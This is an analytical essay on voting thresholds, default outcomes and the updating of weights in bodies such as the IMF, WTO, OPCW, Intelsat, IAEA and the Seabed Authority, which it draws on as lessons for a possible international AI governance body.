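Giving each director one vote in the second count would have left the advanced economies with half of those votes, enough to block any decision. Even when each country has one vote, their directors would hold 42 per cent, far above the advanced economies' share of the membership, because directors from countries such as Canada would also cast the votes of the other countries in their constituencies. A double majority on the board would therefore have its full effect only if the constituencies changed. It would also not help China, which would count for as much as Tuvalu in the second count, and Chowla and colleagues concede that it ignores population.

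The IMF has not adopted the proposal. Making it binding would require an amendment, which the United States could block. Chowla and colleagues suggested that the board immediately start treating a decision as a consensus only if it would pass both counts. This would need no amendment but would depend on the directors' goodwill.

### Whether two hurdles mean more deadlock

Adding a second requirement can never make a decision easier to pass. In the example with four members, half of the possible coalitions could pass a proposal under the first rule, but only a quarter could under the second. The IMF sometimes has to lend within days during a financial crisis, when failing to pass a decision could be harmful.

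Chowla and colleagues reply that each side would know it could not win alone and would look for a compromise earlier. They cite the political scientist Cord Jakobeit, who found that the double majority had not hampered the GEF's development or performance. They also point out that in 2006 IMF members approved quota increases for a few countries with over 90 per cent of the votes and over 87 per cent of the membership, which would have met even the strictest version of their rule.

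The reply is fairly convincing for simple majorities. Developing countries would rarely use their new power to block loans, since they are the borrowers. They would more likely use it against higher charges or stricter conditions, and the creditors would then have to negotiate.

It is much weaker for decisions that need 85 per cent. If 85 per cent of 191 members had to agree, any 29 could block an increase in quotas. The 29 smallest have little more than their basic votes, which come to 0.8 per cent of the total. Chowla and colleagues saw no reason to set the two thresholds at different levels, but the ease of blocking seems to be one. Applying the 85 per cent threshold to a count of equal states would give a small fraction of them the same blocking power that one very large member has under weighted voting. The existing rule for amendments avoids this by requiring only three-fifths of the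 members.

### What makes two groups workable

Separate groups work only if members know which group they belong to and usually stay there. The IMF could not easily divide its votes between creditors and borrowers, because countries move between the two. Chowla and colleagues point out that in early 1997 few people would have expected South Korea to need an IMF loan, yet it borrowed heavily later that year. In good times the borrowers' group might contain only a handful of countries. Formal groups would also undermine the IMF's long-standing principle of treating all its members alike.

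The Montreal Protocol had a more stable dividing line. The developing group consists of developing countries whose yearly consumption of the controlled chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person. The negotiators foresaw that some countries might cross the line, and under the draft of May 1990, a committee member whose status changed would leave by the end of the year. Even so, one delegation in Geneva said it wanted to reopen the definition.

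Groups that rarely change can also become outdated. Kuwait sits on the committee as a developing country and Kazakhstan as a developed one, although Kuwait is much richer per person. China, now the world's second-largest economy, is still in the developing group. The division has lasted partly because changing it would affect who pays as well as who votes. The voting rule is also hard to change. Under UNEP's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee*, any change to these rules needs the same double majority and then the assembly's endorsement.

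Each group must also be large enough that a majority does not require every member. In a group of seven, four members make a majority, so one or two objectors cannot stop the rest. In a group of three, two objectors can block a decision but one cannot. In a group of two, a majority requires both members, so each has a veto over the whole organization. If a group included only today's frontier states, the two or three countries whose companies build the most capable AI systems, then one member, or two acting together, could block any decision.

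## What happens when members cannot agree: thresholds and defaults

Being able to block a decision benefits a member only if it prefers the default, which is what happens when no decision passes. At the IMF, quotas stay as they are unless members with 85 per cent of the votes support a change, so the high threshold helps members that prefer the current distribution.

Suppose 100 states, with one vote each, must decide whether to inspect a laboratory. If the inspection needs 75 votes in favour, any 26 states can prevent it, which protects the suspected state. If the inspection goes ahead unless 75 states vote to stop it, any 26 can ensure it happens, which protects the accuser instead.

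When the threshold is a share of all members, a state that abstains or stays away helps whichever side the default favours. This matters in disputes that many governments would rather avoid, such as the one over Iran at the IAEA.

### Two ways to vote on an inspection

Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The head of the OPCW's secretariat checks that the request meets the formal requirements, and preparations then begin. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It must give them access but may shield sensitive installations and information unrelated to the convention.

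The Executive Council follows the case, but its discussions may not delay the inspection. It can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in the vote.

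Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all 41 Council members, which means 31 votes. Any 11 members can keep the inspection going by opposing the motion to stop it, abstaining or staying away. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, neither can vote but the threshold is still 31, so nine of the other members are enough to keep the inspection going.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default. An on-site inspection takes place only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it.

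| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve the inspection |
| Fewest members that can make it happen | 11 | 30 |
| Fewest members that can prevent it | 31 | 22 |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the accuser | Helps the accused |

The IAEA Board's resolutions against Iran in 2024 and 2025 passed with 20 and 19 of its 35 votes. The same proportions of the test-ban treaty's 51-member council would be about 29 and 28 votes, too few to approve an inspection. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection with the same voting pattern would have gone ahead easily, because only two or three members voted against the resolutions.

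The test-ban treaty reverses its default once an inspection has begun. The inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days and may then continue unless at least 26 of its 51 members vote within 72 hours to stop them. A state that failed to block the inspection therefore needs more allies to end it than it needed to block it.

Nobody has been able to try these rules because the treaty is not in force. Under the text in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), the default is that it stays out of force until all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. Several have not.

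### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The secretariat still prepares for one and reported to the Council on its readiness in July 2025 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) writes that a request would have been "uncharted territory" even after a bomb dropped from a government helicopter killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018.

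Some of the likely reasons are in the convention. The accuser has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its intelligence sources. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, considers whether it should pay some of the cost. The accuser also has less confrontational options, such as asking the Council to obtain an explanation from the other state, which must reply within ten days.

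Arms control specialists also give political reasons for not requesting an inspection. An inspection that found nothing would seem to clear a state its accuser still believed guilty, and the accused state could retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser.

The lack of requests shows a limit of the default. The accuser needs hardly any support on the Council, but some government still has to be willing to make the accusation. The OPCW's routine inspections, which need no accuser, have gone ahead all along. The lack of requests does not prove that the rule has failed, however, since the threat of an inspection at short notice may have deterred some violations.

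### Intelsat's falling threshold

A threshold can also change if members take too long to agree. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites, did this for some of its most important decisions. Each member's votes equalled its quota, which in Intelsat was its percentage share of the investment. The founders based these shares on estimates of international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 61 of the 100 votes.

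Article V of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required the governing committee to try for unanimity. If that failed, a simple majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could pass those alone if a quorum was present. For 14 listed matters, the supporters' votes had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5. The United States held 61 votes, so these matters needed at least 73.5.

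After 60 days without agreement, the required margin for some of these matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5, and the threshold fell to 69.5 votes. The lower threshold applied to the choice of satellite for the first global system, and to budget categories, contracts and launches needed to get the early system working. It did not apply to matters such as charges to users, the terms for new members or amendments.

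*Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists the quotas of the members whose consent this made unnecessary. Britain had 8.4 votes, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Together, the European members had 30.5.

| Members in favour | Votes | At first (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
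| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Every member except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

For the first 60 days, the United States needed at least four European votes even if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it. After that it needed none, because those three countries together had exactly the 8.5 votes it then needed. But if Europe stayed united in opposition, the United States needed all three, including Japan, which had only 2 votes.

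Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) concludes that the lower figure was meant to stop the Europeans from permanently blocking a decision. The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

A US government position paper from February 1964, reprinted in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, gives the first objective as getting a satellite system working "as soon as possible" and aims to bring in partners without delaying the schedule. It also says that American bargaining power might be greatest in the early years, while the country had a monopoly on the technology. A European veto over contracts or launches could have used up much of that time.

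The Europeans had reasons to accept weighted votes. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, notes that the system favoured Western Europe over most of the world, and that Britain explicitly looked to the IMF as a model. Using telephone traffic to set the weights was more controversial. According to the US State Department, Soviet negotiators objected in June 1964 that this measure gave the United States majority control and took little account of television.

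The required margin of 8.5 votes equalled the three allies' combined votes only at first. As new members joined, the founders' quotas shrank in proportion, but the margin stayed at 8.5. If newcomers had taken the maximum of 17 per cent, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had about 7.1 votes between them, and the United States would have needed another 1.4 from Europe or the newcomers.

Forethought reports that Intelsat's committee made most decisions unanimously, so it seldom had to rely on these thresholds. The 60-day limit probably still affected the bargaining, since a European government holding out for concessions on a contract knew when its power to block would expire.

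### How the WTO reversed consensus

The WTO went further and made action the default unless every member objects. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if members adopted it by consensus, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995, members have adopted a ruling automatically unless there is a consensus to reject it, which would require even the winning state to agree.

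The same rule applies to creating a panel, but only from the second request. On 24 November 2026, Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The objection blocked this first request, but if Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the United States will not be able to block the panel alone.

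A losing state can appeal, however, and members cannot adopt the panel's ruling until the appeal is over. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describes a report as subject to the "negative consensus decision rule" unless a party appeals first. Appeals go to the seven-seat Appellate Body. Members fill its seats by ordinary consensus, so any one member can block an appointment.

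The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body until it had too few members to hear cases. The EU's diplomatic service dates the end of guaranteed binding rulings with a right of appeal to 11 December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026). All seven seats are now vacant. The WTO reported that in November 2026 a proposal from 132 members to start filling them failed for the 102nd time because the United States opposed it.

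A state that loses before a WTO panel can now deprive the ruling of legal force by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported that the United States did this in February, when it appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits on the same day that it blocked appointments to that body for the 95th time. The appeal in effect gave the losing side back the veto that reversed consensus had taken away.

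The American government argues that the Appellate Body exceeded its authority by creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Most members want to fill the seats while they discuss reforms. But the American complaint points to a real weakness in the design, which gave a government few ways to correct judges it believed were repeatedly wrong. Reversed consensus made a ruling almost impossible to overturn, and three-quarters of the members must agree to adopt an official interpretation of the rules. Control over appointments therefore became such a government's strongest means of pressure.

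Some members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves. This gives them a working appeal process, but the agreement cannot bind a state that has not joined it.

### Different defaults for different decisions

Decisions on amendments, money and security often have strict voting rules, according to Forethought's overview of voting structures. The World Health Organization requires a two-thirds majority for its budget, the appointment of its head and amendments. The International Seabed Authority decides procedural questions by simple majority but needs consensus to distribute the benefits of mining. ITER has weighted votes but requires unanimity for its budget and the election of its head, among other decisions.

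The next table sets some of these thresholds beside their defaults.

| Decision | What it needs | If members fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the IMF's founding treaty | 85% of votes and three-fifths of members | The old text remains |
| Waiving a WTO obligation | Three-quarters of members | The obligation remains |
| Stopping a chemical weapons inspection | 31 of 41 Council members | The inspection goes ahead |
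| Approving an early Intelsat launch | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 | The margin falls to 8.5 after 60 days |
| Appointing a WTO appeal judge | Consensus | The seat stays empty |

A high threshold for amendments is fairly safe, because the organization can keep working under its old rules. There is a stronger case for letting inspections proceed by default, because a delay may give a violator time to remove the evidence. Budgets and appointments need different treatment again, because if members fail to agree on them, the organization gradually loses the money and staff it needs for everything else, including inspections that members cannot easily vote to stop.

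The founders could prevent this by keeping last year's budget in force and leaving officials in their posts until members choose successors. If the WTO had such a rule for its appeal judges, the United States could not have emptied the Appellate Body by blocking their replacements. But the United States would then have had even less power to correct rulings it considered unlawful, and might have ignored them or left the WTO. A time limit on the extension would preserve some of that power and give both sides time to negotiate while the organization continued to work.

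## How weights and seats change when capability shifts

Any measure of capability goes out of date. Economies grow at different speeds, and a country with no reactors when an organization begins may have dozens a few decades later. The states that would lose from an update to the weights usually have enough votes to block it.

China's position in the IMF shows how large the gap can become. The first three figures in the table are approximate and vary from year to year.

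| Measure | China's share |
|---|---|
| World GDP at purchasing power parity | about 19% |
| World GDP at market exchange rates | about 17% |
| Quota share calculated with the IMF's formula | about 14% |
| Actual quota share | 6.4% |
| Votes | 6.1% |

Japan still has slightly more votes than China, although its economy is less than a quarter of the size at market exchange rates.

### Shares move only when quotas grow

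The IMF's founding treaty requires a member's consent before its quota can change, so no country has to accept a cut. Shares change because some quotas grow faster than others.

Suppose country A has a quota of 60 and country B has 40, while the formula gives each of them half. If members add 20 in new quotas and give it all to B, both have 60 and the shares match the formula. If they raise both quotas by a fifth instead, A has 72, B has 48 and the shares stay at 60 and 40 per cent. A large correction therefore needs a large increase in the IMF's money, and members must agree to distribute it out of proportion to their current quotas.

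They did this in December 2010. The package doubled total quotas and moved more than six percentage points of quota share to under-represented countries. China's share rose from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent, which made it the member with the third-largest quota. European governments also agreed to give up two seats on the executive board.

Members had hoped to finish by October 2012, but the package took effect only in January 2016. It included an amendment to the founding treaty, so it needed American consent, which the government could not give without Congress. *§286xx Quota Increase*, a section of US law, allows the government to consent to an increase of SDR 40,871.8 million only to the extent that Congress provides for it in advance. The increase raised the American quota from SDR 42,122.4 million to its present SDR 82,994.2 million.

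The US Congress approved the money in December 2015, five years after the IMF's assembly approved the package. By then the economic data behind the new quotas were seven years old.

The delay came from domestic politics in the United States, including objections in Congress to the IMF's large loans in Europe, and not from an effort to protect the American share. The US government had negotiated the package, which cut the American vote by only a fraction of a percentage point and left the veto intact. A change in weights can therefore stall even when the member with the veto would lose almost nothing.

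The December 2023 increase avoided the dispute over shares by raising every quota by half, but it has also waited for Congress to approve it. In October 2025, ministers on the International Monetary and Financial Committee, which advises the IMF, hoped to finish the approvals "with no further delay" (IMFC, 2025), and they used the same words the following April. On 14 October 2026, a month before the latest deadline, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to obtain congressional approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

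### The promised realignment

When members left quota shares unchanged in 2023, they promised to discuss redistributing them, possibly through a new formula. In October 2024 ministers still expected the executive board to develop "possible approaches" by June 2025. By April 2025 they had postponed the work to spring 2026 and asked only for principles to guide future discussions. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) describes this change as a downgrade.

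The result was the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which ministers endorsed on 17 April 2026. The text, published by the IMF (2026), is just over a page long and gives no numbers. Under the principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but reforms should protect the poorest members and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. Members have agreed to work on a new formula, although they disagree about whether the present one still meets the criteria they set in 2008.

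The limit on change matters a great deal for China. Its calculated share is between seven and eight percentage points above its actual share, and the 2010 package, the largest recent shift, raised its actual share by only 2.4 points. At that pace, China would need more than three further reviews to reach its current calculated share. That would take more than fifteen years even if members completed a review every five years, as the treaty intends, and the calculated share would change in the meantime.

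Other members would have to give up whatever China gained. The United States could lose about 1.6 points of quota share before its votes fell to 15 per cent and it lost its veto. Since the principles protect the poorest members, much of the rest would probably have to come from Europe. The 27 EU countries have about a quarter of the votes but produce roughly a sixth of world output. If they voted together, they could also block a change in quotas.

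In earlier reviews, European governments defended keeping openness in the formula. A formula based mostly on GDP would suit both the United States and China better, because each has a larger share of world GDP than of calculated quotas. The two countries would still disagree about how to measure GDP, since using purchasing power parity raises China's share and lowers the American share.

Bessent accepts that a realignment should reflect members' positions in the world economy and use a new formula. But he also says that the IMF has enough resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. If it doesn't, members will have no general quota increase to distribute unequally, so their shares will stay the same. Members could still raise a few quotas separately, as they did in 2006 for China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, but that also requires 85 per cent of the votes.

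The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, wants a stronger voice for emerging economies. Its finance ministers and central bank governors repeated this demand in September 2026, citing those economies' growing share of world output, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). In 2025 BRICS leaders also said that a realignment should not come at the expense of developing countries. Under that position, the votes for China's increase would have to come from the advanced economies rather than from Africa.

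Smaller developing countries worry that a formula rewarding size could help the largest emerging economies and hurt everyone else. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported in October that the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share. The G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on monetary issues, wanted protection for small members.

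By late 2026, all sides accepted in general terms that shares should follow the world economy, but they had not agreed on a formula or on which members would lose share. Under the principles, all members should also carry out completed reforms "in a timely manner". The other members probably had the United States in mind, since it had not ratified the 2023 increase, as the Bretton Woods Project (2026) noted that same month.

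### What China paid for votes at the World Bank

The World Bank has moved somewhat faster. In April 2018 its shareholders approved a $13 billion capital increase that raised China's share in the IBRD, the part of the bank that lends to middle-income countries, from about 4.7 to 6 per cent. AFP's *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018) reports that the deal took three years of difficult negotiations.

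The United States supported the package because it limited lending to higher-income borrowers such as China and charged them more. The bank's president at the time, Jim Yong Kim, said that none of the middle-income countries liked the higher charges but that they accepted them because the bank would have more money to lend. China therefore got more votes but worse borrowing terms. Unlike a lender, a body that only sets standards may have nothing besides votes to trade in such a bargain.

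Governments review the IBRD's shareholding every five years. The 2020 review led to no new redistribution, and the current one began in 2025. China has about 17 per cent of world GDP, so the GDP part of the bank's formula alone would give it a share of more than 13 per cent before any adjustment, which is over twice its present share.

The formula does not change shareholdings automatically. Members have to issue new shares, and existing shareholders normally have a right to buy enough of them to keep their percentage. A redistribution therefore depends on some governments agreeing not to use that right. During the review, the United States is also pressing the bank to stop lending to countries that no longer need it. In October 2026 Bessent called the planned end of lending to China "an important milestone". The United States might find a larger vote for China easier to accept if China were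 no longer a borrower, but China would also have less reason to put in more capital.

### A seat that took no debate

The IAEA changed its Board quickly when China joined the agency in 1984. Governments had been arguing for seven years over whether Africa, the Middle East and South Asia should have more elected seats. Mayhew records that in June 1984 the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an additional designated seat for China. The General Conference approved the amendment a few months later.

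China has sat on the Board since 1984, although the amendment did not take effect until 1990. Governments evidently saw no point in making a nuclear-weapon state wait for national ratifications.

This was easy partly because no other country had a comparable claim, so the Board did not need to settle the criteria for being "most advanced". The Board grew from 34 to 35, so no member had to leave, and each existing member's share of the votes fell only from 2.94 to 2.86 per cent. The agency also had an obvious interest in bringing in a country with nuclear weapons.

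The speed annoyed governments whose own requests had not succeeded. Pakistan warned that if the Board refused Africa, the Middle East and South Asia a modest increase, it would face demands for a much bigger one. Canada questioned whether members should reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after adding one for China.

### An enlargement that nobody voted down

Those demands did grow, and during the 1980s Spain and Italy each proposed a Board of 44. Belgium supported Spain's version partly because it preserved the "blocking third", the share of seats a group needs to stop decisions that require a two-thirds majority. Without that, Belgium said, "no proposal for revision had any chance of success". The United States objected that a Board of 44 would cost more, would have more difficulty reaching consensus, and might start to act like a legislature, weakening the General Conference.

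In October 1999 the General Conference finally approved an enlargement from 35 seats to 43. Designated seats would rise from 13 to 18, or from 37 to 42 per cent of the total, and elected seats from 22 to 25. The Far East would have three designated seats instead of two, giving South Korea a much better chance of one. No region would lose a seat, and support at the conference was almost unanimous.

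The amendment has still not taken effect. It needs formal acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members, and by 2025 only 68 of the 120 states then needed had accepted it.

The number of acceptances needed rises with the membership. It grew from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or about 1.3 a year. Actual acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or one a year. At these rates the amendment would never take effect, even if no government withdrew its support. A fixed target, such as two-thirds of the states that were members in 1999, would at least have stayed reachable.

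In 2005 South Korea complained that states "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement". But open opposition explains only part of the delay. The amendment would require every member to be placed in a regional group. This would help the 12 states that cannot stand for election because they have no group, yet most of them have not accepted it either. Parliaments rarely treat a few extra seats on a board in Vienna as urgent, and a government that neglects to ratify has the same effect as one that votes no.

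### The list that needs 90 per cent

Even with 120 acceptances, the Board would still have to adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight regional areas, and the General Conference would have to confirm it. Each vote needs 90 per cent of the members present and voting.

If all 35 Board members voted, the list would need 32 votes, so any four members could block it. In a General Conference of 180 members, it would need 162 votes, so 19 members, roughly the number of Arab states in the agency, could block it.

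The high threshold was a response to a dispute about Israel. Arab governments would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace in the region. A 1997 draft list, printed in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), had placed Israel there because of its geography. Slovenia then proposed raising the threshold for approving a list from two-thirds to 90 per cent, and requiring consensus within a region for any later change affecting it. These conditions made the amendment acceptable in 1999 to the Arab governments, which could use them to stop it from taking effect later.

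Members have never adopted a list. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some said having one would be too politically sensitive, while others said there were several drafts.

The agency's staff do not assign countries to regions, and no regional group has to admit a state that applies. Kazakhstan tried to join one for more than thirty years. It mines around 40 per cent of the world's uranium but could not stand for an elected seat.

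In 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to show "appropriate flexibility". An informal proposal the next year would have required a group that left an application unanswered to give up one nomination for an elected seat, which a state without a group could then take for that term. The groups did not take up the proposal.

Kazakhstan got into the Far East group by threatening a contested election. Regional groups normally agree among themselves whose turn it is for an elected seat, but just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would run for the Far East seat that the Philippines expected to get. After intensive talks on the conference floor, the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board's November meeting, and Kazakhstan then joined.

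The 1997 list had put Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia, and a later proposal put it in Eastern Europe. It ended up in the Far East, which suggests that the problem was more political than geographic. Kazakhstan's success helped only the states in that deal. A country with less uranium and less diplomatic influence would find it harder to make the same threat.

### Founding a rival bank

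A rising state that can't get more votes may set up its own organization. In October 2013 China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which lends for projects such as railways and power lines. The bank opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF's 2010 package took effect. Fifty-seven countries signed up as founders, including Britain, Germany and France, although the American government had urged its allies to stay out.

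The AIIB's founders borrowed much from the older banks. They split 12 per cent of the votes equally among all members, gave each founding member 600 extra votes and tied the rest to shares of capital, which depend largely on GDP. Members from Asia and the surrounding region hold about three-quarters of the capital.

China has about 26 per cent of the votes. Electing the bank's president, increasing its capital or amending its founding treaty takes 75 per cent of the votes and two-thirds of the members, so China alone can block any of these decisions. India, the second-largest shareholder, has under 8 per cent.

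Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, blamed Congress's delay over the IMF package for pushing China towards a separate bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The timing fits, but China had other motives. It had large foreign reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad, and Japan had more than twice as many votes as China at the Asian Development Bank. The AIIB also does not replace the IMF, since it finances infrastructure and does not rescue governments in financial crises.

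The possibility of leaving might also have put pressure on the older institutions. Congress approved the IMF package the month before the AIIB opened, but the package was part of a large budget law, so the timing is weak evidence that the new bank changed any votes.

Only a few states can use this alternative. China could offer tens of billions of dollars in capital, while Tuvalu or Kyrgyzstan could not start a bank that other countries needed. Exit therefore helps the states whose capability has grown most, which are also the states whose departure would hurt an organization most.

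It does not solve the problem of outdated weights either. If India's economy grows faster than China's for the next thirty years, India may ask for a larger share of the AIIB's votes. China would then be the established member, able to veto the capital increase that could give India those votes.

### The delays beside the pace of AI

The table compares these changes. Other members lost little from the IAEA seat, which went to a country whose claim was undisputed. Changes that reduced other members' shares took years, and so did some that only needed many governments to ratify them.

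| Change | Agreed or proposed | In effect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's designated IAEA seat | 1984 | 1984 in practice, 1990 in law | None in practice |
| AIIB | October 2013 | January 2016 | Just over two years |
| IMF's 2010 package | December 2010 | January 2016 | Five years |
| IMF's equal increase of 50% | December 2023 | Awaiting US approval in October 2026 | Nearly three years so far |
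| IAEA enlargement to 43 seats | October 1999 | Not in force in September 2026 | Nearly 27 years so far |

The rankings of AI developers have changed much faster. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9 per cent on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from unnamed models. By February 2025 the lead was under 2 per cent, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The Chinese company DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released a model in January 2025 that nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model from a few months earlier. The American company xAI, also founded in 2023, reached the top of the leaderboard that February.

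If governments had agreed on voting weights in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and faced the same delay as the IMF's 2010 package, the weights would take effect at the end of 2027. They would be based on a ranking from before DeepSeek and xAI existed.

Countries' positions have been steadier than companies'. The United States and China held the top two places while the gap between their best models shrank. Reserved seats for both would have stayed accurate, but votes proportional to measured capability would have needed a large correction within about a year. A third country that clearly reached the frontier might get a seat fairly easily, as China did at the IAEA, if the board could add one without removing anyone.

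Some organizations avoid repeated negotiations by updating their weights automatically. The EU Council revises its population figures every year. After a permanent agreement replaced its interim one in 1973, the satellite organization Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share annually based on how much that member used the system. The American share fell from 61 per cent in 1964 to about a quarter by the early 1980s.

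The United States had less reason to resist this decline because a smaller share also meant a smaller investment. Intelsat could also measure use from its own traffic records, whereas an AI organization would have to rely partly on figures that companies often keep secret. Governments would have a strong reason to dispute any figure that reduced their votes.

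## Whether unequal weight keeps strong and weak states inside

Under weighted voting, powerful states are supposed to join, stay and comply in return for extra votes, and other states are supposed to accept the inequality to keep the powerful ones in. The history only partly supports Forethought's claim that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, "failed to get the US on board without weighted voting".

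### The design of 1982

In the 1970s, mining companies hoped to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put such mining under the International Seabed Authority. Every member has one vote in the Authority's assembly, but a Council of 36 makes most operational decisions. The 1982 text reserved half of the Council's seats, with four each for major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and major exporters, and six for developing countries with special interests.

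The United States voted against the convention. President Reagan complained in July 1982 that the decision-making process did not fairly reflect American interests, but his objections went well beyond voting. The convention would also have:

- made mining companies offer their technology to the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority itself would own
- limited production from the seabed, to protect countries with mines on land
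- obliged member states to help finance the Enterprise's first mine
- let three-quarters of the members rewrite the mining rules after a review conference, even for members that disagreed

Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

### What the 1994 revision offered

By the early 1990s the convention was close to taking effect without most of the industrial countries. Four years of talks led to a revision, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which removed all four provisions. The Enterprise, for example, now has to look for technology on the open market.

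The revision also guaranteed a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, in November 1994. The text does not name the United States, but no other country fits the description. Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep this right even if China's economy became larger, though it has to join the Authority before it can take the seat.

For voting, the Council divides into four chambers.

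| Chamber | Seats | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Major consumers and importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing countries with special interests or regional seats | 6 or more | More than half |

If consensus fails, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the members voting, and no chamber may have a majority against them. When all 36 members vote, it normally takes 13 to block a decision, but three of the four consumers can do it on their own, so the United States could not block one alone.

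The Council can act only by consensus on a few subjects, including the rules for mining, the sharing of revenue and amendments to the mining regime. Any member can block a decision on these subjects, so a permanent seat would give the United States a permanent veto over all three. Its designated seat at the IAEA gives it considerably less power.

Individual applications have the opposite default. If the Authority's expert commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the application passes. Two votes in a chamber of four are enough to block a rejection, so the United States and one ally among the consumers could protect an application that the other 34 members opposed.

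### Why the United States stayed out anyway

The revision brought in nearly all the remaining states. Germany joined in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997, and none of them received a weighted vote. By April 2025 the Authority had 169 member states plus the EU, according to Modern Diplomacy's *New Turmoil in Regulating Deep Seabed Mining on the High Seas* (2025).

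The American government signed the revision too and took part as a provisional member until 1998. But ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block ratification, although the navy and presidents of both parties had supported joining.

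Opponents objected to giving an international body authority over American companies and to sharing revenue from offshore oil and gas. They also argued that the United States already had the rights it needed under customary law. Some worried about being outvoted, so weighted votes might have won over a few senators, but the other objections would have remained. The Senate had also accepted equal votes before, when it approved the IAEA's Statute in 1957.

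The lack of weighted votes therefore explains part of the refusal in 1982 but little of what has happened since 1994. Forethought offers its explanation tentatively. The better explanation for the later period is that a minority of senators could block a treaty the government wanted.

### Licensing alone

In 1980, before the Authority existed, Congress passed a mining law as an interim measure until an international regime was in place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). The government issued four exploration licenses, and companies gave up two of them in the 1990s. Lockheed Martin held the other two but thought them largely worthless unless the United States ratified the convention, The Free Press Journal reports. American companies also could not get the Authority's contracts through their own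 government, because a state that has not ratified the convention cannot sponsor them (Keating-Bitonti, 2022, *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*). Staying out therefore hurt a few companies, but not the senators who opposed the treaty.

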